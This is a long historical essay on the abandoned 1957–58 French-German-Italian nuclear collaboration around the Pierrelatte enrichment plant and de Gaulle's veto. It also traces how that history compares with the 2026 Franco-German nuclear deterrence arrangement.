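The plant's expected output makes a yearly delivery look more likely. American estimates from 1958, based partly on French information, put Pierrelatte's output at 4 kilograms of fully enriched uranium a day in 1963 and 10 kilograms a day in 1964. The plant would have made Italy's 60 kilograms in 15 days at the first rate and in six at the second. Even if delivered every year, 60 kilograms would have been under 2 per cent of output at the 1964 rate, a poor return on a 10 per cent share of the cost. The estimated dates proved much too early, and the estimated quantities may have been too high. The ministers may also have had a smaller plant in mind in April.

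The Italian payment of $16 million a year is also hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent share. If it was a tenth of the yearly bill, the three countries expected to spend $160 million a year, more than the 1955 estimate for the whole plant. If $1 billion was at least three times the original French estimate, as "several times" suggests, that estimate was no more than about $330 million, and Italy would have paid a tenth of it in about two years. The share and the sum could both be right if Italy was to pay only briefly, or if its payments also covered running costs; otherwise one of them is wrong.

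### Material

The only benefit explicitly promised in the known terms is enriched uranium for Italy. Neither Moretti nor Soutou reports how much enriched uranium West Germany would have received.

The Italian terms, as Moretti gives them, leave unclear what Italy could do with its uranium. Research reactors can also run on highly enriched fuel, so Italy could have declared the uranium civilian, but that would have put it under Euratom's controls. Declaring it military would have avoided the controls but given up the cover story.

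West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and Italy still lacked leading physicists willing to build them. A stock of French uranium would therefore have been more useful to either country as a contribution to weapons made in France, or as a reserve in case these obstacles were removed, than as the start of a national arsenal.

West Germany also had a civilian reason to want enriched uranium. By 1963 it depended entirely on the United States for the enriched uranium its power reactors used, and Hughes reports that the Germans found the American rules burdensome. This need was less pressing in 1958, when the country had no nuclear power stations, but it was easy to foresee.

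A partner that withdrew could have kept any uranium already delivered, unless the contract required its return, and the stock would have lasted indefinitely because uranium-235 decays so slowly. But even on the French timetable, Italy would have had to pay for about five years before it could receive anything. A partner that left in 1961 would have had no uranium, and any refund would have depended on terms that the historians do not report. France completed the plant alone, and it began producing uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent on 29 March 1967, according to The Press' *Enriched Uranium* (1967). By then Italy would have paid nearly 90 billion lire, or about $140 million, for its first delivery.

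### Know-how

A partner that helps pay for an enrichment plant learns little about building one unless its own engineers work on the project or it at least receives drawings and test results. Neither Moretti nor Soutou mentions a right to such access in the April agreement. The CEA did invite officials from the German defence ministry to discuss technical as well as financial details at the end of July, which suggests that the ministers had left the matter for later.

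Italy's reported terms included money and uranium but no exchange of engineers. Germany was better placed to learn the technology, because France wanted the help of German industry. A German firm that developed seals for the compressors would have had to learn how the machines worked and what the uranium gas did to them. It would have learned much less about the barriers, unless the French had asked for help with those too. In 1963 McCone and Seaborg thought the Germans might come to see a share in the French programme as a way for their industry to advance in nuclear technology. The French had reason to be wary of this. In April 1963 a counsellor at their embassy in Washington said that France definitely did not want German technical participation and probably would not accept even money. But he spoke for de Gaulle's government, and the ministers of 1958 had sought both German money and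 technical help.

Know-how would have survived a country's withdrawal better than anything else, because the country would have taken its engineers with it. France would also have kept any solutions German firms had found at Pierrelatte if West Germany had then pulled out.

It is less certain how useful the knowledge would have been outside the project. Only a country able to pay for another diffusion plant could have made full use of it, and France could hardly afford the first. Germany also did not depend entirely on France for enrichment know-how, because it was stronger in a different technology, the ultracentrifuge, which separates the isotopes by spinning the gas very fast. McCone and Seaborg thought the Germans were well placed to help France with it but still needed at least two years of intensive work to develop an economical version.

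### A say over use

As historians describe it, the agreement gave France's partners no vote on what happened to the plant's output. They would have needed a say in both how France divided the uranium among weapons, reactors and countries, and who could use any weapons France made from it. Soutou's suggestions about dual keys and wartime delivery concern only the use of weapons. Paying 45 per cent of the cost would not have given Germany the same share of control unless the contract had provided for it.

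A partner's leverage would have been strongest while France still needed its money. Once the plant was running on French soil with French operators, Bonn or Rome could at most have stopped paying. McCone and Seaborg described much the same bargaining problem in 1963. They expected Paris to refuse Germany any meaningful control, and Germany to refuse money without it, but thought that rising costs might persuade the French to give up "a modicum of control". Chaban-Delmas had been much more willing to share than de Gaulle was in 1963. April 1958 was therefore a good time for Bonn to demand a firm right to a say, but there is no sign that Strauss got one.

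Some American officials expected German money to bring political influence even without formal rights. According to the archive's summary, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *German Participation in Pierrelatte Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1963) warned of a Franco-German military alliance that could dominate Western Europe. That seems exaggerated, since France would have owned the site and Germany's role would mostly have been to help pay for it. But a French government that depended on German money every year would have found it harder to ignore German wishes, at least until the plant was finished.

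A country that withdrew would have lost its say over how France used the uranium it had helped pay for, and its past contributions would have continued to support the French weapons programme. A new French government could also have taken that say away from partners that stayed. This was a real risk in the spring of 1958. The National Assembly brought down Félix Gaillard's government on 15 April, a week after the signing, and by mid-May Chaban-Delmas was no longer defence minister.

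## How the nuclear collaboration ended, June to December 1958

Charles de Gaulle became prime minister of France on 1 June 1958, less than eight weeks after the three defence ministers agreed to fund the enrichment plant jointly. On 17 June he chaired a restricted council (a closed meeting of the few people who dealt with the subject), which suspended the nuclear work with West Germany and Italy. Moretti, in Bini and Londero, attributes the suspension to a general principle that a country should never share atomic weapons with others.

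Most historians end the nuclear story there. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, write that the project stopped as soon as de Gaulle returned to power, and that nobody seriously considered making nuclear weapons jointly after 1958. Soutou calls the order to end it de Gaulle's first foreign-policy decision after his return. De Gaulle gave the order within seventeen days, while also dealing with a war in Algeria and a new constitution, so he had probably made up his mind before he took office.

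### Why de Gaulle refused to share

The principle applied to any partner, but de Gaulle explained it mostly by talking about Germany. According to Lappenküper's *Das „Wunder“ von Colombey* (2012), he argued that German atomic armament was the last cause of war in the world, or one of the last. Badalassi and Gloriant take this well-known remark as a sign of how much the Soviet Union, and therefore the West, feared a German bomb. On that reading, de Gaulle worried more about what Moscow would do than about what the Germans would do with the weapon.

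De Gaulle's remarks to his ministers that September, after his first meeting with Adenauer, support this reading. He said that Germany's back was broken and that it could have no ambition of conquest for a long time. He can hardly have expected a German attack, but there was a separate danger that the Soviet Union would attack to prevent a German bomb, which France would have been supplying.

De Gaulle also cared about France's rank. In the same week as his meeting with Adenauer, he wrote to President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposing that the United States, Britain and France direct the Western alliance together. TIME's *NATO Difficult Partner* reported his insistence that France, unlike the Germans or Italians, had "world responsibilities". F-I-G, however, had grouped France with Germany and Italy.

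American law gave de Gaulle a further reason to keep the bomb national, though it can only have been a secondary one, because he had stopped the joint work two weeks before the law changed. On 2 July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States transfer nuclear material to countries that, in the State Department's summary, had already made substantial progress with atomic weapons. Britain qualified but France did not. Félix Gaillard's cabinet had envisaged joint production with Germany and Italy if this kind of discrimination continued, so by its reasoning the amendment was an argument for going ahead. But the amendment also favoured countries that built a bomb by themselves, which gave a French leader who wanted to be treated like the British a reason to pursue a national programme.

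### Telling Bonn and Rome

During the French crisis in May, Adenauer had told his cabinet that de Gaulle would wreck Europe if he came to power. The news about the nuclear work reached Bonn in early July, two or three weeks after the council. Lappenküper writes that de Gaulle ended the cooperation on his own authority and that Adenauer could only feel snubbed. When the French asked Adenauer soon afterwards whether he would come to Paris at the end of the month, he refused, saying he had several appointments he could not postpone and then a holiday on Lake Como.

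Baumann (2002), in *Die organisierte Zusammenarbeit*, also finds that Adenauer took the French withdrawal very badly, and links his reaction to a German fear that de Gaulle would seek an understanding with Moscow. De Gaulle had signed an alliance with Stalin in 1944. In mid-July General Hans Speidel, the German who commanded NATO's land forces in Central Europe, passed on a report that the Soviet Union had offered France an alliance and help with its bomb in return for leaving NATO. The report was probably unfounded, but Bonn was inclined to take it seriously.

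De Gaulle meanwhile wanted good relations with Germany on other terms. On 5 July, within days of the bad news reaching Bonn, he told Dulles that Adenauer's time as chancellor was a historic chance to settle relations between the two countries. Adenauer finally visited him at his country house in Colombey-les-Deux-Églises on 14 September. De Gaulle said he would look favorably on a peaceful German reunification, provided that Germany left existing borders alone and renounced atomic arms. This went beyond Adenauer's 1954 promise, which covered only manufacture on German soil, a limit F-I-G had depended on.

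It is much less clear when the Italians found out. Moretti gives no date, and some of what he reports suggests that the French told them late or vaguely. If the June meeting at which the CNRN agreed terms for the plant took place after the 17th, French negotiators were settling Italy's contribution to a project that their own government had just suspended. The Italian defence staff was still deciding what to do about those terms at the end of August, which it would not have needed to do if it had known that the plant had been called off. Perhaps nobody had told the staff, or the Italians may have thought that the decision covered weapons but not the plant.

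### Did de Gaulle want a European bomb?

Moretti doubts that the principle announced in June explains everything. Jacques Chaban-Delmas, who signed both the November protocol and the April agreement, was a Gaullist, and it is odd that he spent five months on a plan de Gaulle rejected outright. One explanation is that de Gaulle had been out of office for twelve years and his followers had to make decisions without him. Chaban-Delmas was also serving in Gaillard's cabinet, which had discussed the plan and wanted it. Still, it would be surprising if he had signed knowing that de Gaulle objected.

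There are also reports that de Gaulle approved of the collaboration. According to Taviani's memoirs, de Gaulle assured Pietro Quaroni, the Italian ambassador in Paris, that he favoured a "European atomic bomb". According to Strauss's memoirs, de Gaulle told Quaroni that he himself had been the mastermind behind the project all along. If both accounts are true, de Gaulle made these claims at about the time he was stopping F-I-G.

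Taviani's and Strauss's accounts are weak evidence. The two men published them more than thirty years later, and neither took part in the conversation. Both had signed the agreements that de Gaulle cancelled. A dispatch from Quaroni himself would be much stronger evidence, but Moretti, who quotes many of the ambassador's letters on other points, cites none for this one. The phrase is also ambiguous. De Gaulle could have called a French bomb European because it would help defend Europe, without meaning that Germans or Italians would ever have a say over it.

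De Gaulle met Amintore Fanfani, the new Italian prime minister, on 7 August, and the accounts of their talk are harder to sort out. In a version that Leopoldo Nuti found in the British Foreign Office archives, de Gaulle stressed the importance of cooperation in military research and even mentioned developing a European atomic bomb. Fanfani is supposed to have told this to Adenauer, and the two agreed to explore the idea with extreme caution. But the remark had passed through Fanfani, Adenauer, Adenauer's private secretary and a diplomat before it reached London.

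Fanfani's diary confirms only that the subject came up. He wrote that he had made peace between de Gaulle and Adenauer by starting their planned conversation on the atom. Moretti sees no particular military meaning in this, and suggests that if de Gaulle did mention a European bomb, he may simply have been toying with his guest. De Gaulle and Adenauer had certainly been at odds. On the same day, the French chargé d'affaires in Bonn reported that Adenauer, after refusing for a month, now meant to visit de Gaulle in September. Fanfani may have been referring to that visit, and may have mentioned the atom because Adenauer felt insulted over it.

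De Gaulle's actions are stronger evidence than any of this. The council's decision and his demand at Colombey that Germany renounce atomic arms both suggest that he opposed the collaboration, and the friendly remarks reported between the two are second-hand at best. He may well have said something encouraging to the Italians, since he wanted their support in Europe and could do so without committing himself to anything.

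### What happened to the plant

In late July, the CEA invited German defence officials to its talks on the enrichment plant. The council had suspended the cooperation about six weeks earlier, and Bonn had known of the suspension for a few weeks. The CEA almost certainly knew of it too, because Pierre Guillaumat, who had run the CEA since 1951, was now de Gaulle's minister for the armed forces.

One possible explanation is that French officials were continuing despite de Gaulle's order, as they did with Israel. Soutou reports that de Gaulle also ordered an end to nuclear cooperation with Israel once he understood how far it went, but that for a long time people in the administration, the laboratories and industry mostly failed to carry out the order. They delayed, even after 1961, and probably did not tell him everything. Officials who did this over a plutonium plant in the Negev could also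 have kept talking to Bonn about uranium.

A simpler explanation is that the CEA still wanted the money. De Gaulle's principle ruled out sharing weapons, but a partner could still pay for an enrichment plant and get reactor fuel in return. This would have been an excellent bargain for France but a poor one for Germany, because cheaper American fuel was available and the defence ministry had no obvious reason to pay for it. The invitation is therefore compatible with de Gaulle's veto. It is evidence that discussion of the plant continued for a few weeks after the shared bomb had been dropped, but there is no sign that the Germans ever paid.

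Italy then withdrew from the plant, expecting the withdrawal to be temporary. Moretti mentions two explanations and does not choose between them. An article by Achille Albonetti attributes the decision to unease about de Gaulle, while Barbara Curli's book of conversations with Felice Ippolito, the CNRN's secretary general, cites a lack of resources. Ippolito was in a good position to know, since his committee had agreed to find the money. The two explanations could both be true, because Italy had always been less interested in the uranium than in its place beside France and Germany, and it had little reason to strain its budget for a partnership that the senior partner no longer wanted.

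Fanfani's government probably bears little of the blame for ending the nuclear effort, although Nuti has suggested that it might count as an accomplice. At the end of August, ten weeks after de Gaulle's decision, the Italian military were still considering what to tell the ministers. Rome was not turning against the triangle as a whole, either. Antonio Segni, who had replaced Taviani as defence minister, strongly supported it. In the spring Quaroni had proposed turning the arms agreement into a political one, so that Italy and Germany could steady France from inside. Vittorio Zoppi, Italy's ambassador in London, doubted that anyone could restrain the French that way, but by September Fanfani was trying out a milder version of the idea.

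The last trace of the nuclear side is an Italian military paper of 10 December 1958, which mentions the joint scientific research commission. Moretti thinks the three countries probably decided to close the commission that month, and sees no reason to assume that France forced the decision on the others. He may be right, but how they reached the decision matters less than it seems, because the commission may never have been meant to work on weapons, and three governments can easily agree to close a body that has lost its purpose. When Fanfani complained to Adenauer about the atomic mess in mid-December, he already spoke of it as over.

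### Was the project already dying?

Moretti uses this evidence to argue against the standard account. He thinks de Gaulle only finished off "a very sick or maybe incurable atomic body", and that two obstacles would have remained even if de Gaulle had not objected.

The first was American technology. German officers wanted the best equipment available, much of which was American, so they had limited enthusiasm for standardising on European designs. The French already regarded this as a "big problem" in January 1958. It mattered for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs an aircraft or missile to carry it. The bomb has to fit its carrier, and a pilot needs wiring and controls to arm it and set its fuse. France could not have adapted its bombs to an American fighter without American help, which Washington had good reason to refuse. Moretti, borrowing a word from Strauss's memoirs, calls combining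 a French weapon with an American plane "illogical". West Germany chose an American fighter, the Starfighter, after the Americans hinted that they would eventually equip it for nuclear weapons.

The timing makes the Starfighter a weak explanation for the collapse. The Germans chose it in the autumn of 1958, months after learning that there would be no French bombs. Before they learned this, they had a good reason to buy the French Mirage, as Strauss's later explanation of the Starfighter purchase implies. De Gaulle's veto may therefore have led to the choice of aircraft. The French complaint of January is better evidence for Moretti because it came before the collapse, but it describes a difficulty in the partnership, and the three ministers still signed the April agreement.

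Moretti also sees the Soviet Union as an obstacle. He argues that Moscow would not have stood by even if the Americans had helped generously, and that Washington would never have upset its coexistence with the Soviets by backing the project. His argument about Moscow is persuasive, because the Soviet Union began to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin in November 1958, and the discovery that West Germany was paying for bombs in France would have come at a particularly bad time. But he overstates Washington's opposition. In December 1957 Dulles had put the idea of a joint nuclear weapons authority to Adenauer, which suggests that he had not ruled out all support.

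The Soviet reaction is an awkward argument for giving de Gaulle a smaller part in ending the collaboration, because he gave the danger of war over German atomic arms as his reason for stopping it. If he was right about that danger, it helps to explain his veto and cannot also be a separate cause that made the veto unnecessary.

The West German government's caution could also support Moretti's argument. In Badalassi and Gloriant's book, Andreas Lutsch argues that West German leaders understood how dangerous any military nuclear venture, alone or with France, would be without American approval. This suggests that Adenauer would have drawn back if Washington had objected firmly. But Washington had not done so by June 1958, and Adenauer had told Strauss to go ahead with the plant.

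In June, however, Germany and Italy were still willing to continue, and it was France that stopped. Strauss and Taviani had signed in April, and the CNRN was agreeing on sums of money. Germany and Italy could do nothing without France, which owned the reactors and the test site and was to have the plant on its soil. France could go on without them, and did. If Italy had dropped out first, the others would have lost a tenth of the money, by the usual figures. Adenauer's anger also suggests that the collaboration was not already doomed, since he would have had little reason to feel insulted if the French had merely cancelled something that everyone was ready to give up.

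Considering the plant and the bombs separately resolves part of the disagreement. The plant was feasible, since France finished it alone, though years late and far over budget. German money would have made that easier. Shared bombs were always much less likely. The partners had not settled who would hold them or who could order their use, the Americans had not yet decided to object, and Moscow would have objected at once. So Moretti is probably right that Germany and Italy would not have had French warheads by 1963 even if de Gaulle had stayed in retirement. But his decision in June kept the partners from finding out.

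The June suspension also lasted because of de Gaulle, who remained in power until 1969. The ministers had suspended the nuclear work once before, in January 1958, but had resumed it after eleven weeks. In September 1959 Quaroni still believed that Italy might persuade France to bring atomic matters back into the three-power talks, though he thought domestic politics made it impossible for Rome to try. Moretti calls Quaroni's hope illusory.

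### What the military committee kept doing

On 16 June 1958, the day before de Gaulle's council, the Italian air force general Enrico Cigerza wrote of promoting the spirit of the three-power pact "for the best future of the union for the defense of Europe". He could continue this work for years because de Gaulle left the Tripartite Military Committee alone. The ministers had created the committee in January, and it had always dealt mainly with conventional weapons.

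Its members discussed tanks, missiles and aircraft. A shortage of money often limited Italy to occasional contributions, but Moretti found that its representatives gave valuable advice on the Transall, a military transport plane usually regarded as a purely Franco-German project. He reports Soutou's view that conventional cooperation was going quite well in the early 1960s, although it fell short of France's hopes.

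Nuclear weapons kept coming up in these discussions of conventional weapons. When the committee's air commission met in Rome on 11 May 1960, its missile group failed to agree on a common programme for air-to-ground missiles, so each delegation listed the missiles it wanted. Four of the seven types listed were to carry nuclear warheads. Italy and France wanted one of these "as soon as possible", and France and Germany planned to have two others by 1963 or 1964. All three countries could agree on the characteristics of only one missile, which was conventional.

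That November the French and German defence ministers agreed to develop a strike fighter together, which would have become the standard aircraft of both air forces. A commission was to choose between two prototypes. One was the French Mirage III V, a vertical take-off jet able to carry nuclear weapons. In December the two countries invited Italy to take part, through the air commission. In nuclear terms the project went further than the 1958 arrangement, under which Germany was only supposed to buy a Mirage, but Moretti found no significant follow-up.

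The longest of these discussions concerned a French air-to-ground missile, the AS-30, and its planned nuclear version, the AS-33. In October 1961 Pierre Messmer, the French defence minister, proposed to his Italian counterpart, Giulio Andreotti, that their countries produce such missiles together with Germany and others. Andreotti answered that the Americans had promised Italy a better deal on their own missile, the Bullpup. The Italian air force took more than a year to decide, and its main consideration was which missile was more likely to come with an atomic warhead. By April 1962 the Bullpup was ready to carry one safely, while American experts were still helping the French study how to fit one to the AS-30.

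In June 1962 France asked Italy for money towards research on the nuclear version. De Gaulle, back in power for four years, refused to share the bomb, but this evidently did not stop French officials from asking others to help fund the means of delivering one. The Italians were more worried about being left out of Franco-German talks on a new tank. In January 1963 their air force declined the French nuclear-capable missiles because it preferred weapons that the Starfighter could certainly deliver. The attraction of American aircraft decided the matter, as Moretti thinks it would have done for the bomb.

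Some of the three-power commissions went on meeting until 1973, and Italy withdrew the following year.

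## What each country did instead, from 1958 to 2026

De Gaulle's decision of June 1958 deprived France of its partners' money, but it can hardly have delayed the first French bomb, which the CEA was already preparing to make from its own plutonium. On 13 February 1960 France exploded a device of about 70 kilotons in the Algerian desert, more than four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The air force first went on nuclear alert in 1964, and a missile submarine made its first patrol in January 1972. The 1964 and 1972 dates come from *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), his speech at the Île Longue submarine base.

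France had nuclear bombers on alert three years before the Pierrelatte plant first produced weapon-grade uranium in March 1967. The early bombs used plutonium. The plant was more useful for the hydrogen bomb, which France first tested in August 1968.

France paid for the whole plant. The final cost was probably higher than the 1963 estimate of $1 billion, or about 4.9 billion francs, since the work took four more years. Under the usual cost-sharing split, West Germany and Italy would have paid $550 million of that estimate. France might not have finished the plant much sooner with their money, because the delays were technical.

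According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on 1960, France refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons for any forces on French territory unless France had primary control of them. American officials spent the second half of that year discussing how much to help the French. They knew that any help would set a precedent for the other allies, and Eisenhower left office without a decision.

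### West Germany: American warheads and the multilateral force

West Germany accepted American nuclear weapons for its forces with the warheads kept in American custody, an arrangement France refused. From the early 1960s, German squadrons flew Starfighters that could carry American nuclear bombs, and German units had American rockets and, later, Pershing missiles.

This arrangement was much like the dual-key version of F-I-G, except that the United States held the second key and West Germany did not have to pay for an enrichment plant. West Germany probably also got the weapons sooner.

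West Germany still wanted a larger share in nuclear weapons after F-I-G ended. The United States first suggested a multilateral NATO nuclear force in 1960, and West Germany became its keenest European supporter. The version that the allies discussed in 1963 and 1964 called for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The members would have owned the fleet jointly, and each ship would have had a crew from several countries. West Germany was ready to pay about 40 per cent of the cost, close to its share of the French plant, which is usually given as 45 per cent. It would have had a vote on firing the missiles, but the United States would have kept a veto. Britain was unenthusiastic, France was hostile, and President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964.

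Washington then gave priority to an agreement with Moscow, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and not to accept the weapons or control over them from anyone, directly or indirectly. States with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over or help others make them. West Germany signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975.

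Adenauer's promise of 1954 had not ruled out receiving bombs made in France, and F-I-G had relied on that. After 1975 the treaty barred West Germany from receiving them. France did not join the treaty until 1992. The American bombs on German bases remained lawful in NATO's view, because the United States kept custody of them in peacetime. Strauss, who had signed both F-I-G agreements, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions".

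### Italy: thirty missiles and a long resistance

Italy turned to the Americans before its military had finished considering the French plant. In late July 1958, about six weeks after de Gaulle's council, Amintore Fanfani discussed the Jupiter missiles with President Eisenhower and suggested that the two countries "work it out as routine by the military". According to Nuti, Fanfani's government bargained hard and got the United States to pay much of the cost.

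The United States deployed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy from 1960 to 1963 under a dual-key arrangement. It also supplied about 90 anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads, and later Starfighters and heavy howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. In November 1958 Italy's representative at NATO wrote that, for the time being, Italy was "closer to the nuclear club than France is" because it hosted the warheads. France had tested its own bomb by the time the Jupiters entered service.

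The Italian defence staff wanted more than missiles. In 1960 it tried to word an agreement with Washington on military atomic energy so that the United States could one day release weapons or special nuclear materials to Italy. The attempt delayed the text until December, then failed. It suggests that someone in Rome still wanted the kind of material that Pierrelatte was to have supplied, though how seriously is unclear.

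Dual key also gave Italy little power to keep the missiles, since its veto covered only their use. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration decided to withdraw the Jupiters, which were obsolete and vulnerable, and Italy agreed.

Italy, like West Germany, then backed the multilateral force and felt betrayed by the treaty. On 20 February 1967 the Supreme Defence Council, which brings together the president and senior ministers, discussed an American and Soviet draft of the treaty. Fanfani wrote in his diary that almost everyone was hostile to it, and that President Giuseppe Saragat seemed to him ready to sponsor an Italian bomb. Paolo Emilio Taviani, who had signed the F-I-G protocol in 1957, was among the ministers who argued against a national bomb. His position was consistent enough, since F-I-G had offered Italy access to a shared weapon rather than one of its own. The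 council rejected a national bomb but decided to demand large changes to the treaty.

Italy and West Germany coordinated their criticism in private because, having been allies in the Second World War, they were anxious not to be seen ganging up. Both wanted the treaty to have a limited duration and thought that permanently dividing Western Europe into nuclear and non-nuclear states might be fatal to a European federation. Italian diplomats also sought out other critics, from Japan to India.

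Italy signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until May 1975, when it deposited its ratification on the same day as West Germany and the Benelux countries. Nuti offers only tentative reasons for the change of mind, because many of the Italian papers are still closed. Italy remained interested in joint control. When NATO prepared to deploy new American missiles after 1979, Italy seems to have been the only West European country to insist on a real dual key.

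### Did the partners learn to make weapons?

There is no evidence that West Germany or Italy learned anything about nuclear weapons from F-I-G, and they had little opportunity to. The nuclear collaboration was officially active for about eight weeks after the November protocol and, following a pause in early 1958, for about ten weeks after the April agreement. Ministers and officials spent that time negotiating, and the French invitation to technical talks in July 1958 concerned only the enrichment plant.

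The lack of evidence for a transfer of know-how is not quite conclusive, because French law permanently closes archives that could help someone make nuclear weapons. But a real transfer would also have left traces in West Germany's and Italy's later programmes, and neither country had a weapons programme in which to use the know-how.

West Germany and Italy both later joined enrichment projects. In 1970 West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to develop centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, eventually built a plant in Germany. Italy bought into Eurodif, a consortium formed in 1973 to build a diffusion plant beside Pierrelatte. Both projects supplied civilian reactor fuel, under inspection. The failure of 1958 therefore at most delayed West Germany's entry into enrichment, which came through a different joint project and a different technology.

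### The Franco-German arrangement of 2026

For half a century after that, Germany largely left the question of French weapons alone. In the 1990s Paris proposed "concerted deterrence", but Bonn did not take it up. Chancellors Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz declined Macron's later invitations to talk (de Weck, Ricken and colleagues, *Franco-German Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Start Now*, 2026). They preferred to strengthen Germany's conventional forces in the hope of keeping the American commitment.

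Friedrich Merz, the current chancellor, changed course because he doubted that commitment and feared Russia. On 2 March 2026 Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", in which allies join French nuclear exercises and French nuclear-capable aircraft can disperse to allied bases. He named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners, but not Italy.

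The same day, France and Germany published a separate agreement, the *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026). It set up a nuclear steering group to discuss doctrine and coordinate strategy, including the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. The two countries also agreed to make joint visits to strategic sites and to have German conventional forces take part in French nuclear exercises.

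At a meeting in July at the Nörvenich air base, near Cologne, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) confirmed that the president and the chancellor would chair the group together and that its consultations would be confidential. Rafales of the French strategic air forces flew to the base for the meeting. On the way, two of them and two German Eurofighters refuelled in the air together, according to the German defence ministry's release *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026).

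The ministry expected German soldiers to join a French exercise in the autumn, but it is unclear whether they had done so by early December. Britain and Sweden did take part in exercises with France. On 20 October British Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*. France and Sweden then held their first exercise under the new policy, without actual nuclear weapons, according to Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026). In such exercises, the partner's aircraft can protect or refuel the French bombers, but only France carries the bomb.

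### What France shares and what it keeps

Macron said at Île Longue that France would not share the final decision, its planning or its execution. France alone will also decide what counts as its vital interests, the unspecified things it would use nuclear weapons to protect. He therefore offered no guarantee in the strict sense. Germany can tell the French president what it regards as a mortal threat, but it cannot oblige him to agree.

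Production also remains French. According to the French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the CEA's military division is responsible for the nuclear material and for designing and making the warheads. France has dismantled the plants that made the material and now recycles an existing stock, so there is no longer a plant like Pierrelatte for a partner to help build.

Neither the March declaration nor the July conclusions mention joint financing. Macron said at the July press conference that Paris would keep paying for the French nuclear programme, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Bundeswehr will take part in French nuclear exercises*. Germany will still spend money on supporting systems such as early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles, which are meant to help Europe manage a war before it becomes nuclear. These systems would be useful to Germany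 even if the arrangement with France ended, whereas a 45 per cent share in a plant on the Rhône would have been of little use without French cooperation.

| | F-I-G, 1957–58 | France and Germany, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Joint nuclear work, with a shared enrichment plant in France | French only |
| Money | Reported shares of 45, 45 and 10 per cent for the plant | France pays for its own nuclear forces |
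| Nuclear material | Uranium for Italy; no known figure for Germany | None for Germany |
| Decision to use | Never settled | French president alone |
| Consultation | Defence ministers and a military committee | Steering group under president and chancellor |
| Exercises | None reported | German conventional forces join French ones |
| Secrecy | Secret protocol | Published texts, confidential talks |

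The 2026 terms promise Germany much less than F-I-G did. They also give it less than NATO does, since German aircraft are still assigned to deliver American bombs in a war. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) notes that France plans to deploy aircraft temporarily to its allies but does not envisage stationing nuclear weapons there. But the more modest promises of 2026 were easier to keep. Germany has already received some of what France promised, starting with the visit to Nörvenich, whereas F-I-G never produced any of its nuclear benefits.

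France and Germany also handled the Americans better this time. In 1957 the partners told Washington about F-I-G piece by piece, and their accounts conflicted. Macron said the new work had been fully transparent to the United States. Höller (2026) reported in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* that remarks by a senior Pentagon official suggested the Trump administration tacitly approved. The two governments insist that their cooperation adds to NATO's nuclear sharing and does not replace it. This is easier for Washington to accept than a rival bomb would have been, especially when the United States wants Europeans to do more for their own defence.

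This combination of close relations with Germany and sole French control of the bomb is much like de Gaulle's policy. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the offer as updated Gaullist policy, intended partly to prevent proliferation by giving allies a greater stake in the French deterrent.

### Arguments over going further

De Weck and colleagues argued for a more ambitious arrangement a week before Macron's speech. They say that as long as Germany relies on American nuclear protection, Washington can put pressure on it over trade as well as security. They think France will have to be less ambiguous about when it would use its nuclear weapons if it wants to reassure Berlin. They also expect nuclear cooperation to build trust that the two countries badly need when they work together on conventional arms. Germany abandoned the Franco-German fighter project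 in 2026 after years of industrial quarrels.

Some of the options they raise would have been familiar in 1958. France might station weapons in other countries, or let partner air forces deliver them in an extreme emergency, which is close to one of the arrangements Soutou suggests for F-I-G. A larger French arsenal would be expensive, and they think even a far-right government in Paris would find it hard to turn down substantial German money. They admit that stationing weapons abroad could raise questions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that Russia might see it as escalation. De Gaulle similarly worried about how Moscow would react to a German bomb.

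Public opinion is more favourable than it was in Adenauer's day. In a poll of December 2025, 75 per cent of Germans supported talks with France on nuclear deterrence, up from 54 per cent in March. In another poll, 64 per cent of French voters favoured sharing nuclear deterrence with Germany. But respondents may have had very different arrangements in mind, and supporting talks does not imply wanting French bombs at a German base.

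The main objection concerns control. Bernard Rogel, a retired admiral who was Macron's chief military adviser, argues in *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* (2025) that a deterrent is credible only if one person can decide quickly, so adding more "keys" would ruin it. He favours dialogue and allied participation in exercises but wants the weapons to stay under national control.

His argument is convincing against a force that France could use only with its partners' consent, but weaker against sharing a few weapons. The dual keys in Germany and Italy left American presidents free to fire all the other American weapons, and France could likewise keep sole control of its submarines. But France would have fewer weapons to spare than the United States. The cuts of 2008 left it with fewer than 300 warheads, and Macron has only now ordered an increase. He also objects to a firmer promise, even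 without shared keys, because he thinks a rigid guarantee would lower the threshold for nuclear war and leave adversaries less uncertain.

Other critics think France has already gone too far. Kamenka (2026), in *Avec « sa dissuasion avancée », comment Emmanuel Macron entraîne la France*, calls the change dangerous and complains that parliament did not debate it. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more favourable, but concludes that the French effort depends on NATO's nuclear arrangements continuing. If so, the French effort would be a poor replacement for the American guarantee should those arrangements end, which is the case that worries Berlin most.

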